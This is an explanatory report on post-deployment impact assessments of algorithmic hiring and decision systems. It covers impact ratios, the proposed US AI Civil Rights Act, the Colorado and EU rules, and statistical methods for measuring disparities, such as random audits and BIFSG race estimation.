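# Post-deployment impact assessment of algorithmic systems: detecting harm, triggering audits and informing developers

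## Algorithmic systems in use and the parties who assess them

A post-deployment impact assessment examines how an algorithmic system has affected people since an organisation began using it. An algorithmic system is software that makes, ranks or informs decisions about people, together with the way an organisation uses that software. Employers use such systems to sort job applications, banks to decide on loans, and public agencies to settle benefit claims or choose which families a social worker visits. In one design for overseeing these systems, the organisation checks for harm at regular intervals. If it finds any, an outside auditor examines the system, and the company that built the software receives a summary of the audit.

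The definition covers use as well as code because much of the harm starts with use. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, a framework for public agencies from the AI Now Institute, Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) argued that an evaluator of the risk scores that criminal courts consult has to know both the mathematics of a score and what judges and police officers enter and how they interpret the result.

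A hypothetical company builds a hiring tool that scores applicants from 0 to 100 based on their answers to a form and a twenty-minute online test. Twenty employers license it, among them a warehouse operator and a hospital chain. Each employer sets the minimum score for an interview, and its own recruiters choose whom to hire. A close real counterpart is pymetrics, a vendor whose software scored applicants on how they played a set of online games. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained pymetrics' records from December 2018 to December 2022, covering about 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

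### What each party can see

The company in the example is the developer, the organisation that builds or substantially modifies the system. The twenty employers are deployers, who use it to make or support decisions. An employer that writes its own screening software is both developer and deployer. An independent auditor is an outside examiner who had no part in building, selling or using the system and has no financial interest in the result beyond the fee. The affected people are the applicants, including those who never learn that software scored them.

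The developer has the model, the training data and the results of its own tests. If it hosts the tool, it also has every score. It usually doesn't know whom the employer interviewed or hired, or which low scorers a recruiter let through anyway. The pymetrics records held a score and a recommendation for each application, so Bommasani and colleagues treated "do not recommend" as equivalent to rejection, reasoning that nobody could read all of the 2,404 applications that an average position drew. Employers also decided whether pymetrics could collect demographic data, and only about 40% of applicants had reported their race. A developer that wants to look for harm may therefore lack the demographic data it needs.

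The deployer has the other half of the information, which covers its applicants, its decisions and, if it keeps records, what happened to the people it chose. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports an audit of Barcelona Activa, a city employment agency that searches for candidates on TalentClue, an outside vendor's platform. The vendor gave neither the agency nor the auditor its matching rules, its ranking weights or the results of any fairness tests it had run. The agency had no record of which candidates the platform left out of its search results, and it did not systematically collect data on what happened after it sent a shortlist to an employer.

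Some harms can be detected only by comparing results across deployers. Of the pymetrics applicants who applied for ten positions, 4% got "do not recommend" for all ten, which is more than chance would produce. Each employer saw only one ordinary rejection for each of these applicants. In the invented case, all twenty employers could check their own records in good faith and still not find an applicant who was rejected everywhere.

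Knowledge is divided in this way across AI supply chains generally, not only in hiring. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) describes how each party typically sees only its own portion of the chain and controls only the components it manages. Commercial confidentiality is part of the reason, and contracts could loosen it. But *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) also points to risks that arise from the interaction of several suppliers' work and appear only once the system is in use, so nobody can disclose them beforehand. Companies can also be liable for failing to act on dangers they knew of or could have foreseen, and *A relationship and not a thing* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2022) argues that this gives them an incentive to stay ignorant.

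Applicants know things that no database records, such as that the online test froze whenever a screen reader was running. But they cannot compare themselves with other applicants, so they cannot tell from a single rejection whether it is part of a pattern. An auditor could in principle combine the developer's information with the deployer's, but only with access to both. In Barcelona the auditor had five years of the agency's records and still had to infer the platform's behaviour from its outputs.

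### Selection rates and impact ratios

Measuring harm in hiring usually starts with the selection rate, the share of a group that gets the favourable outcome. If 100 men and 100 women apply to the warehouse operator in a year, and 50 men and 25 women get interviews, the selection rates are 50% and 25%. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, so for women it is 25 / 50 = 0.5.

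Under the four-fifths rule, long used in the United States, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Bommasani and colleagues use the term "adverse impact" only when the ratio is below 0.8 and the gap is statistically significant. The threshold comes from 1978 guidelines associated with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. The commission has approved a final rule rescinding those guidelines, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026), so 0.8 is better described as a convention among researchers and auditors than as settled federal guidance. EU and Spanish law have no equivalent number.

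It matters a great deal whose applicants go into the ratio. Here is one year of the invented case:

| Employer | Men: applied / interviewed | Women: applied / interviewed | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse operator | 100 / 50 | 100 / 25 | 0.50 |
| Hospital chain | 100 / 50 | 100 / 45 | 0.90 |
| Other 18 employers | 1,800 / 900 | 1,800 / 864 | 0.96 |
| All 20 together | 2,000 / 1,000 | 2,000 / 934 | 0.93 |

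A developer that pools all the data gets a ratio of 0.93 and sees no problem. The pymetrics data showed a similar pattern. Across all applications, the software recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. When each job was analyzed separately, 10.6% of the positions with enough data showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to those positions.

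A low ratio does not by itself establish disparate impact, which is an unjustified difference in outcomes between groups, whether or not anyone intended it. The warehouse operator may be able to show that the job needs a forklift licence, that fewer of the women who applied hold one, and that no fairer requirement would do. A ratio is also different from harm. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability*, a study of impact assessment in several fields, distinguishes measurable impacts from harms. In its hiring example, unequal error rates for men and women are the impact, and unfair exclusion from the job is the harm. The measurement can miss the harm altogether. Barcelona Activa's records contained no candidates aged 55 or over, although that age group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force, so an assessor could not calculate a selection rate for the group or check its ratio against the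 0.8 threshold.

### Why testing before release is not enough

Suppose the developer tests its tool on 100 men and 100 women before selling it, and 60 of each score above 60. The impact ratio at that cutoff is 1.0. The warehouse operator has far more applicants than interview slots, so it raises the cutoff to 75. Only 30 of the men and 18 of the women in the developer's test scored above 75, so the ratio falls to 0.6 even though the model hasn't changed.

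Deployers often adapt the systems they use. Some pymetrics clients split the "recommend" group into two tiers, and others used five. Clients also shaped the models, because pymetrics had at least 50 of a client's current employees in a role play its games, then trained the model to pick out people who played similarly. The company tried to remove group differences from every model, and outside researchers, in a study that pymetrics funded, found this constraint in the seven models they inspected. Adverse impact still appeared in use, even when Bommasani and colleagues applied one standard cut-off to every position, so differing thresholds cannot be the whole explanation.

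At the Barcelona agency, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. An auditor who visited only in 2017 would have judged the agency differently from one who visited only in 2022. Galdón-Clavell notes that the candidates, the labour market, staff habits and the platform itself can all change over such a period.

A score's effect also depends on how recruiters use it. Recruiters at the hospital chain might open every application and treat the score as a hint, while those at the warehouse might reject everyone below the cutoff without reading their applications. Testing the software alone would not reveal this difference. At Barcelona Activa, one analyst handles each vacancy, translates the employer's requirements into search filters and keywords, and then picks the shortlist by hand. The agency keeps no record of why an analyst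 chose those keywords or candidates, so nobody can determine later which step introduced a disparity.

Another difficulty is that release tests compare a system with its specification, which may itself be the problem. Data & Society calls this the specification dilemma: a system can do as much harm when it works exactly as specified as when it fails to. Testing before release is still useful because it is the only kind of check that can stop a bad tool before it causes anyone to lose a job.

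### Assessment, monitoring and audit

People often use the terms impact assessment, continuous monitoring and audit loosely. An impact assessment documents how a system affects or may affect people, and who is responsible for it, at one moment or over one period. Continuous monitoring tracks chosen figures while the system runs, such as weekly selection rates at the warehouse. It detects changes quickly, but only in the figures someone thought to track. An audit examines a system against a stated question or standard, and is preferably done by an outsider.

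*Examining the Black Box* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2020) distinguishes two meanings of "audit". A bias audit is a narrow test of one hypothesis, usually from inputs and outputs alone, and researchers or journalists can often run one without anyone's permission. A regulatory inspection looks at the whole system, including the organisation and staff around it, and requires either legal powers or the deployer's cooperation. A full audit of the warehouse operator would have to be much more like an inspection.

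Impact assessment for algorithms began as a forecast. Reisman and colleagues modeled it on environmental impact statements, in which an American federal agency sets out the likely effects of a project before going ahead. Under their framework, a public agency that wanted to acquire a decision system would describe it, assess its possible effects on different communities, publish the results and take comments before committing to a contract. The framework also proposed renewing each assessment on a schedule, perhaps every two years, and giving outside researchers access to the system in use. But an agency could make only a minimal update if little had changed, and the public had the most influence before the purchase.

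The Ada Lovelace Institute distinguished algorithmic risk assessment, which considers a system's possible effects before use, from algorithmic impact evaluation, which examines its actual effects on a population after use has begun. Its example of the first was Canada's online questionnaire, which government departments must complete and which sets further duties according to the level of risk. Its example of the second was Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners in child protection receive a risk score for each referral. Stanford researchers compared outcomes before and after the county introduced the score. They found moderately better accuracy among the cases that screeners sent for investigation, slightly worse accuracy among those they did not, and no large or consistent differences by race or age. Other reviews of the tool reached different conclusions, and critics worried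 that the evaluation had made the whole practice seem more respectable.

A recurring assessment examines what happened, as an evaluation does, but on a regular schedule. It also tends to be carried out by a different party. University researchers studied Allegheny County's system, whereas a yearly check usually falls to the deployer, which would have to report on itself.

Even a thorough assessment can fail to change anything. Young and Kneese (2025), in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, describe one they worked on in San José, California, where the city was testing cameras that could detect tents and lived-in vehicles. Residents told the assessors that officials might use the images to punish homeless people. The city dropped tents and lived-in vehicles as detection targets after a newspaper story raised many of the same concerns. Young and Kneese write that such assessments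 rarely contain anything that compels an organisation to act on the findings. Mandatory audits are meant to fill that gap.

### From a first check to the developer

Any check that ends in a yes or a no can be wrong in two ways. Suppose the hiring tool is doing harm at four of the twenty employers, and the yearly check flags five: three of those four, and two where nothing is wrong. The two are false alarms, and those employers pay for audits they did not need. The fourth harmful case is a missed harm. Its employer files a clean result, and the tool harms next year's applicants too. A stricter benchmark, say 0.9 instead of 0.8, would probably catch more harm but also raise more false alarms. Small groups make both errors more likely, because when only ten women apply, one decision changes their selection rate by ten percentage points. The chance that a test detects a real difference of a given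 size is called its statistical power.

In the invented case, the warehouse operator would carry out a yearly screening assessment, a first check for harm during the past twelve months. A trigger, which is the rule or event that calls for a deeper assessment, might be an impact ratio of 0.5 or a run of complaints about the online test. The operator then hires an independent auditor for a full audit of the tool and of how its recruiters use it. The auditor reports to the operator, which sends the developer a shortened account, the summary report. In the developer review, held at regular intervals, the developer reads its customers' summaries and decides whether the tool needs changing. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025), a bill not yet enacted, would make a chain of this kind compulsory. An employer whose screening finds no harm sends the developer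 no summary.

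## A bill that links yearly checks, audits and reports to developers

Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts and four other Democrats introduced the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, S. 3308, on 2 December 2025. It went to the Senate's commerce committee the same day and was still there in September 2026, according to LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *US SB3308* (2025). The companion House bill, H.R. 6356, went to two committees on the same date. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes them first. The text is still useful because it sets out each step linking yearly checks, audits and reports to developers, and a later law on the same plan would have to settle whatever it leaves open.

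### Who does what, and by when

The US Senate bill applies to software that makes or informs a "consequential action", meaning one likely to have a material effect on a person's access to things such as work, housing, health care, credit, insurance or public benefits. Section 102 links the yearly checks, audits and reports to developers. In the bill, the screening assessment is called a "preliminary impact assessment" and the full audit a "full impact assessment". Some results go to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and some to the other company.

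| Step | Who acts | On what finding | Deadline | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening assessment | Deployer | None needed | Once a year | If it finds no harm, the FTC |
| Full audit | Independent auditor, whom the deployer engages | Harm during the reporting period | None | Deployer |
| Summary report | Deployer | A report from the auditor | 30 days after the auditor's report | Developer |
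| Filing and publication | Deployer | A completed full audit | 30 days after completion | FTC (full assessment and summary); the public (summary) |
| Developer review | Developer | Summary reports from deployers | Once a year, then 30 days to file | FTC (full review and summary); the public (summary) |

The 30-day limits start only once a report or review exists. The bill sets no deadline for the deployer to engage an auditor or for the auditor to finish, so a developer could learn of a harm long after it began. Both companies must keep all these documents for at least ten years. An employer that wrote its own screening software may combine the developer's and deployer's duties if the result meets the requirements for each.

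The bill's definition of a deployer may leave out public agencies. It covers any person who uses the software "for a commercial act", meaning one done for money or something else of value. A bank that lends money clearly fits, but a public agency that decides benefit claims may not, even though public benefits are on the list of consequential actions and the definition of a developer expressly includes companies that build for government. Read literally, the bill could require a company that sells software to a welfare office to have it audited, without requiring the office to do a yearly check. In *A view from DC*, a 2024 opinion piece about an earlier version, Zweifel-Keegan took the bill to cover public-sector decisions too, so the drafters may have meant to include public agencies.

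### What counts as harm

The bill defines harm as a more than trivial adverse effect on a person or group that meets at least one of three conditions: it occurs on the basis of a protected characteristic; it involves force, coercion, harassment, intimidation or detention; or it infringes a constitutional right. The first condition will usually be the relevant one for a hiring tool. Protected characteristics include race, sex, age and disability, as well as income level, limited English proficiency and veteran status.

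An online test that freezes whenever a screen reader is running would probably qualify, because it affects people on the basis of disability. A tool so inaccurate that it rejects good applicants almost at random would not qualify, however many it rejects. Another section of the bill requires software to perform at a reasonable level, but failing to do so doesn't trigger an audit.

Unlike a disparate impact, a harm also doesn't have to be unjustified. For disparate impact, the company must show that the practice is necessary for a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest. On this reading, the warehouse operator should bring in an auditor before arguing about whether forklift licences justify the gap. But an employer might treat harm and justification as a single question, decide that the licence explains the gap, and record no harm. The phrase "on the basis of a protected characteristic"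 leaves some room for that.

Once the deployer has engaged an auditor, the bill fixes what the audit must cover:

- the harm that resulted, or was reasonably likely to have been produced, during the year
- the extent of any disparate impact, how the software produced it and how the auditor measured it
- the types of data that went into the software, with a description of every field, and whether the same data also served to train or modify it
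- whether the software produced the outputs it was expected to produce
- how the deployer used the software to make decisions, in detail
- what the deployer did to prevent or reduce harm, including staff training, with recommendations for monitoring
- anything the FTC adds by rule.

Nothing on the list requires the auditor to speak to the people affected. The pre-deployment audit has to describe any consultation with affected communities, but the post-deployment audit does not, even though by then the auditor could ask real applicants.

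The deployer's auditor may not get to examine the model. Under the bill, the developer can either cooperate with that auditor or hire an auditor to assess its own "policies and practices" and provide the report on request. Both companies must also take reasonable measures to give the deployer's auditor all necessary information. The bill doesn't make clear how that duty fits with the developer's right to choose the second option.

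### A lower bar before deployment than after

Before release, the developer and the deployer must each consider whether a harm is plausible and, if it is, hire an independent auditor. Harm seems plausible for almost any hiring tool, so the developer in the invented case and its twenty customers would probably each need an audit, making twenty-one before all the employers are using the tool.

After release, the deployer checks for "any harm that resulted from the covered algorithm" during the year, and calls in an auditor only if it identifies actual rather than plausible harm. The bill has no provision for a deployer that cannot tell whether its algorithm caused harm. For example, the employment agency Barcelona Activa had nobody aged 55 or over in its records, so it could honestly have reported that it had identified no harm to older candidates.

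A company that knows little about a tool's effects therefore needs an audit before deployment, because it can hardly rule out harm, but the same lack of evidence excuses it from an audit a year later. There is a case for requiring stronger evidence after a year, but it assumes that the deployer has collected that evidence. A year of real decisions should be more informative than a forecast, and requiring an audit whenever harm is plausible would send nearly every hiring tool to an auditor every year.

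The auditor considers harm that was "reasonably likely", as does the developer in its review. Only the deployer, which decides whether either of them gets involved, applies the stricter test of whether harm actually resulted.

However, the paragraph on full assessments applies "in the event that the covered algorithm resulted in harm", whether or not the deployer noticed. The FTC or an applicant's lawyer could therefore argue that an employer broke the law by overlooking a real harm and not engaging an auditor. A state attorney general could seek $15,000 per violation or 4% of the company's average annual revenue, whichever is greater, and individuals could sue for at least $15,000 per violation. These penalties give employers a reason to check properly, but only if somebody else can discover the harm.

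### Where the findings go

A deployer that finds no harm records how it checked and why it reached that conclusion. It submits the record to the FTC but sends nothing to the developer. Suppose the warehouse operator reports a harm and the other nineteen employers do not. The developer gets one summary and cannot tell whether the nineteen checked carefully and found nothing, checked poorly, or never checked, and those possibilities call for very different responses. Raw data would be of limited help, because the bill requires contracts that stop the developer from combining one customer's data with another's.

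The FTC would have to publish the assessments it receives in a searchable public repository. A finding of no harm may or may not count as an "impact assessment" for that purpose. If it does, the developer could look up its nineteen other customers' findings there.

Much would depend on rules that the FTC would have to write within two years of enactment. The FTC would have to specify what information and factors the screening assessment considers. That rule could fix the problem of missing evidence, for instance by making employers declare any group they could not assess. The FTC would also have to specify what companies' published summaries must contain, and how much more information a developer may request from a deployer, for what purposes and by what process.

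The summary that goes to the developer is not expressly on this list. The rulemaking clause refers to the public summaries in subsection (e)(1)(C), but the developer's summary is in subsection (b)(3)(B). The omission may be a drafting slip. The FTC has a general power to make whatever rules the section needs, and a deployer could simply send the developer the public version. Without a rule, however, a two-paragraph letter might pass as a summary. That would give the developer little basis for the judgments it is supposed to make from the summary: what data the customer puts in, how performance in use compares with the tests before release, whether the software is causing a disparate impact and for which group, and whether to modify it.

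The developer might be better off waiting for the repository, which would hold the full assessment minus personal data and possibly trade secrets. But the FTC would not have to open the repository until about two and a half years after the bill became law.

### "Audits all the way down"

Supporters want to restrict biased algorithms in decisions that shape people's lives. MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers government technology, reported endorsements from civil rights, digital rights, labour and consumer organisations. It added that no federal regulations governed AI when Markey reintroduced the bill, and that Republicans were considering a moratorium on state AI laws. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law supported the drafting of the 2024 version. Zweifel-Keegan heard the Lawyers' Committee's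 president repeat the saying "anything about us without us can never be for us", which fits the bill's duty to consult affected communities before deployment.

The pymetrics records are evidence for checking more than once, because a law that required audits only before release would have missed the adverse impact that appeared in use.

Even so, the 2024 version contained at least six types of mandatory assessment, according to Zweifel-Keegan, who runs the Washington office of IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. Zweifel-Keegan described them as "audits all the way down" and found that the bill does not directly explain why people should trust an auditor if they cannot trust a company's own account of its software. Zweifel-Keegan pointed to another proposal, the VET AI Act, which would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write specifications for outside evaluators.

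The 2025 text disqualifies auditors with ties to the software or to a company that uses or offers it, and provides for a federal job classification in algorithm auditing. But its definition of an independent auditor requires no particular training or method, and the deployer chooses and pays the auditor. Companies would also have to publish a notice that the audit "does not guarantee that this algorithm is safe", which suggests that the drafters themselves had modest expectations.

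The regress stops because full assessments go to the FTC and eventually to the public, so a researcher or a competitor could expose a careless audit. Cost is a more serious objection. Twenty-one audits for one hiring tool is a lot, even though the developer must share its own report on request, which saves its customers some repeated work. The effort is also badly distributed. A system whose owner has admitted a harm gets an audit, a developer's review and a public summary, but if the owner has reported no harm, nobody has to examine the system again unless the FTC decides to.

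### Colorado repeals its yearly assessments

Colorado came closer to putting yearly assessments into practice. *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*, by the law firm Constangy, explains that the state's 2024 act, SB 24-205, would have required deployers of certain "high-risk" systems to run risk-management programmes, carry out impact assessments and take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The act required annual assessments and reports to the state's attorney general, but it did not make deployers hire an independent auditor.

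None of this took effect. The act was due to start on 30 June 2026, but on 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed and replaced the 2024 provisions. The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

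The replacement drops the risk-management programmes and the annual assessments. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), in *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*, list these among the old act's most burdensome requirements. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, counts the assessments among the "important safety and testing requirements" that the state gave up. Because the old act never took effect, Colorado has no results to show whether the assessments were worth the burden.

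The remaining provisions are mostly notice, record-keeping and rights for individuals. Under the new law, a woman rejected by the warehouse operator would be told that software had materially influenced the decision, and she could correct a wrong entry in her personal data. She would not learn how the women's selection rate compared with the men's, and none of the duties these lawyers and advocates describe would require the employer to work that out. Rights of this kind can help catch a mistake in one person's file, but they are much less useful for detecting a pattern that shows only across all the files.

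### Monitoring without an audit in the European Union

Under the European Union's AI Act, which calls a developer a "provider", information is supposed to reach the developer sooner and without an audit first. Most of the Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which normally include software for sorting job applicants. *Article 26*, as reproduced by the European Commission, requires a deployer to monitor such a system according to the provider's instructions and, where relevant, inform the provider.

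If the deployer has reason to think the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must also tell the provider or distributor and the national regulator without undue delay, and stop using the system. If it identifies a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately, and then the regulator.

That first threshold, a system that "may" present a risk, is closer to the American bill's pre-deployment test than to its post-deployment test. If the warehouse operator had been in Spain, its impact ratio of 0.5 might have obliged it to alert the developer at once, before anyone had established the cause. But no independent person would have had to examine the system, and a deployer that noticed nothing would not have had to file a finding with anyone. The wording is also open to dispute when the employer has not followed the instructions,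 for example by setting a cutoff that the developer advised against.

The provider must run a post-market monitoring system that collects and analyses data on the AI system's performance throughout its life. The European Commission's *Article 72* allows this data to be "provided by deployers" or to come from other sources, but sets no timetable for deployers and no minimum content for what they send. The Commission was originally to adopt a binding template for providers' monitoring plans, but now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a voluntary one.

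Serious incidents have a firmer deadline. The provider must report them to the regulator no later than 15 days after it, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of them (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents*). The definition includes breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and the Commission's draft guidance gives discriminatory loan approvals as an example, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. Unlawful discrimination by a hiring tool would presumably count as well. But the concept of an incident fits a crash or a wrongful arrest better than a gap in selection rates. Such a gap builds up over months of ordinary decisions, and the 15-day period won't start unless someone calculates the rates and notices it.

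The Act does not require deployers to look for bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a July 2026 amendment, allows them to process sensitive data such as ethnicity when that is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but expressly creates no obligation to do so. They also may not pass the sensitive data to anyone else. An employer that found a disparity by ethnicity could report its conclusion to the developer but could not share the records behind it.

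The same regulation delayed much of this arrangement. The deployer's duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The stated reasons are that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

It is less clear whether providers' duties have started. The amendment does not name Articles 72 and 73 among the postponed provisions, and Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* treats them as in force since 2 August 2026 for AI in some regulated products. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not yet apply, and neither do the requirements that providers are supposed to monitor their systems against. It is hard to see how a regulator could enforce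 the two articles before those rules and requirements apply.

Another provision exempts high-risk systems that are on the EU market before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly. Later copies of the same model are also exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer could keep using a hiring tool launched in November 2027 without the Act ever requiring it to monitor the tool or tell the developer what it found, as long as the tool's design stayed much the same.

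## What a recurring assessment measures

The Senate bill leaves it to the FTC to specify what a screening assessment must consider. Whatever the FTC specified, someone at the warehouse operator would still have to work out how to calculate whether the system harmed anyone. That person would have to choose which decision to examine, which outcome to measure, which groups to compare, and what baseline and period to use. Any of these choices can make a harmful system appear harmless.

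### Choices that come before the data

At the warehouse, the tool scores each application, a recruiter picks people to interview, and a manager hires. Suppose the recruiter interviews 50 of the 100 male applicants and 25 of the 100 female applicants, and the manager hires five people from each group. The impact ratio for women is 0.5 at the interview stage, because women were interviewed at half the rate of men, and 1.0 at the hiring stage, because five of the 100 applicants in each group got a job. The manager offset the tool's effect this year but might not next year, so an assessor who wants to know about the tool has to measure the interview stage as well.

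The outcome is whatever the assessor counts as a good or bad result. Interviews are easy to count, but to check whether the hiring tool was right about people, the assessor needs evidence of how well they did the job, such as whether they stayed for a year or how a supervisor rated them. Both measures are imperfect, because people leave jobs for reasons unrelated to their performance, such as a change in a bus route, and supervisors' ratings can reflect prejudice.

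When choosing the groups to compare, the assessor must also decide who belongs in the pool. *Civil Rights Standards for 21st Century Employment Selection Procedures* (Center for Democracy & Technology, 2022), a set of proposals from American civil rights groups, defines a "candidate" as anyone about whom the software makes an employment decision, including people who never applied. That definition would suit a platform like the one in Barcelona, which can leave people out of a search without their knowing that it took place. The assessor can also narrow the pool, for example by comparing only the men and women who hold a forklift licence. This is fair if the job needs the licence, but otherwise it hides the harm caused by requiring one.

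The baseline is what the assessor thinks would have happened without the tool. One option is the earlier process. If the warehouse's recruiters used to read every application and produced an impact ratio of 0.4, the gap has since narrowed, although women still get interviews at half the men's rate. The tool may not be the reason, because the applicants and the labour market may also have changed. A holdout group avoids that problem. The employer sets aside a random share of applications, perhaps one in ten, and recruiters decide on those without seeing a score. Both groups of applicants come from the same months, so a difference in their results that is too large for chance is probably due to the tool. The drawbacks are the recruiters' time and the small number of people in the holdout. The developer's tests before release are the easiest baseline to obtain but also the weakest, because they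 can't reflect later changes such as the warehouse's higher cutoff.

The Senate bill sets the period at a year, and the civil rights groups propose an audit at least annually. A year can be too long. Suppose the warehouse interviews half of all applicants until the end of September, then raises its cutoff and interviews half the men but a quarter of the women for the last three months. With steady numbers of applicants, the impact ratio for the whole year is 0.875, which is above 0.8. Monthly figures would show the drop but would be based on far fewer people. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) list the best interval for monitoring among the field's open questions in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST that is mainly about generative AI.

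### Selection rates, error rates and calibration

Suppose an all-knowing observer could tell which of the warehouse's 200 applicants would do the job well. The interview numbers are the same as before:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Interviewed | 50 | 25 |
| Interviewed and would do the job well | 40 | 20 |
| Rejected | 50 | 75 |
| Rejected but would do the job well | 10 | 15 |
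| **Selection rate** | 50% | 25% |
| **Share of good applicants rejected** | 10 of 50 = 20% | 15 of 35 = 43% |
| **Share of interviewees who would do well** | 80% | 80% |

The selection rates differ widely, but they don't measure whether the rejected women were suited to the job. In this example, 35 women were suited to it, compared with 50 men, so even a perfect tool would have produced an impact ratio of 0.7 and failed the four-fifths test.

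Comparing error rates across groups shows whether the tool treated people who deserved the same result alike. A woman who would have done the job well was more than twice as likely to be rejected as an equally good man. That is a serious harm, and a perfect tool would not have caused it.

A score is calibrated if it means the same thing for each group, as it does here. Among both men and women, four in five interviewees would do well, and so would one in five of the people rejected. An employer that checked only calibration would correctly conclude that the tool's recommendations were equally reliable for both groups, but would miss the 43%.

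When the groups differ in the share of people who would do well, even a better tool generally can't satisfy all three measures unless it is perfect. To give women the same error rates as men, the tool would have to select 28 of the 35 suitable women and 13 of the 65 unsuitable ones for interview. The impact ratio would rise to 0.82, but only 68% of the women interviewed would do well, against 80% of the men. Choosing between these measures is partly a judgment about which mistakes matter most. A deployer that chooses after seeing the results can report whichever measure the tool passed.

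### Outcomes that arrive late, or only for some people

No real employer could fill in that table, because employers never learn how the people they rejected would have done. The warehouse could not know that 15 of the women it rejected would have done the job well. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

One way around it is to select some people at random. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) already does this when it examines tax returns. Most of its tax audits go to returns that a risk score or some other process has picked out, but it also examines a random sample of returns nearly line by line. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, pooled 71,878 of these random examinations from 2010 to 2014. They wanted to know whether Black taxpayers faced more tax audits than other taxpayers who had underpaid by the same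 amount. For each group and each size of error, they calculated:

audit rate at that error size = (share of the group's audited returns with an error that size × the group's overall audit rate) ÷ (share of all the group's returns with an error that size)

The first two quantities come from ordinary tax audits. The last includes people the IRS never chose to investigate, so it has to come from the random sample. Among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low- and middle-income workers, the estimated audit rate was higher for Black claimants at every level of underpayment. Ordinary audits don't check every item on a return, so they may miss some errors, but that would distort the comparison only if they missed errors more often for one group than the other.

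The warehouse could copy the method at little cost by interviewing a few randomly chosen low scorers every month. A bank would have to make loans it expected to lose money on, which is harder to justify to shareholders, and perhaps to the borrowers.

Delay is a separate problem, because some tax audits take years to finish. Elzayn and colleagues relied mainly on returns for 2014, the latest year with complete results when they did the analysis. A yearly screening assessment can't wait that long. An organisation already knows whom it selected this year, so it could report those selection rates now, alongside error rates for people it assessed two or three years ago.

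Even when an outcome is available, it may not mean what its label suggests. The IRS tracks the "no-change rate", the share of tax audits that bring in no extra money, and treats a low rate as a sign that it is choosing the right returns. But if someone doesn't answer its letters, the IRS disallows the claim and counts the case as a change. According to *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, IRS officials had found that Black taxpayers were less likely to respond. The IRS also uses past results to plan future tax audits, so it could end up seeking out people who don't answer letters. GAO recommended calculating the rate with and without the cases in which the taxpayer didn't respond.

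### Estimating race from names and addresses

The IRS does not ask taxpayers their race, so Elzayn and colleagues estimated it with Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding. This method starts with the share of the population that is Black, then adjusts it for each person according to how common their first name, surname and neighbourhood are among Black people compared with everyone else.

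Suppose 12% of a population is Black, so the odds that a random person is Black are 12 to 88, or about 0.14. Suppose also that a taxpayer's first name is three times as common among Black people as among others, the surname is twice as common, and living in the taxpayer's neighbourhood is four times as common. The odds that the taxpayer is Black are then 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 times as high, or about 3.3, which is a probability of 77%. The multiplication assumes that names and neighbourhoods are unrelated within each racial group, which Elzayn and colleagues acknowledge is probably false.

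The result is a probability that each taxpayer is Black. An assessor still has to turn millions of these probabilities into two audit rates, one for Black taxpayers and one for non-Black taxpayers. The obvious way is a weighted average, in which a taxpayer with a 77% probability counts as 0.77 of a person in the Black rate and 0.23 in the non-Black rate. This tends to understate a real gap, because every uncertain case mixes the two groups. The alternative is to fit a straight line relating the chance of a tax audit to the probability of being Black, and read off the difference between 0% and 100%. This overstates the gap if names and neighbourhoods predict tax audits for reasons other than race, such as income.

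Elzayn and colleagues worked out the size of each error. If Y is whether the IRS audited a return, B whether the taxpayer is Black, and b the estimated probability of that, then for large samples:

- weighted estimate = true gap − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)
- straight-line estimate = true gap + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b)

The first covariance is positive if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more than non-Black taxpayers with the same estimated probability. The second is positive if, within each racial group, people with a higher estimated probability face more tax audits. When both are positive, the true disparity lies between the two estimates.

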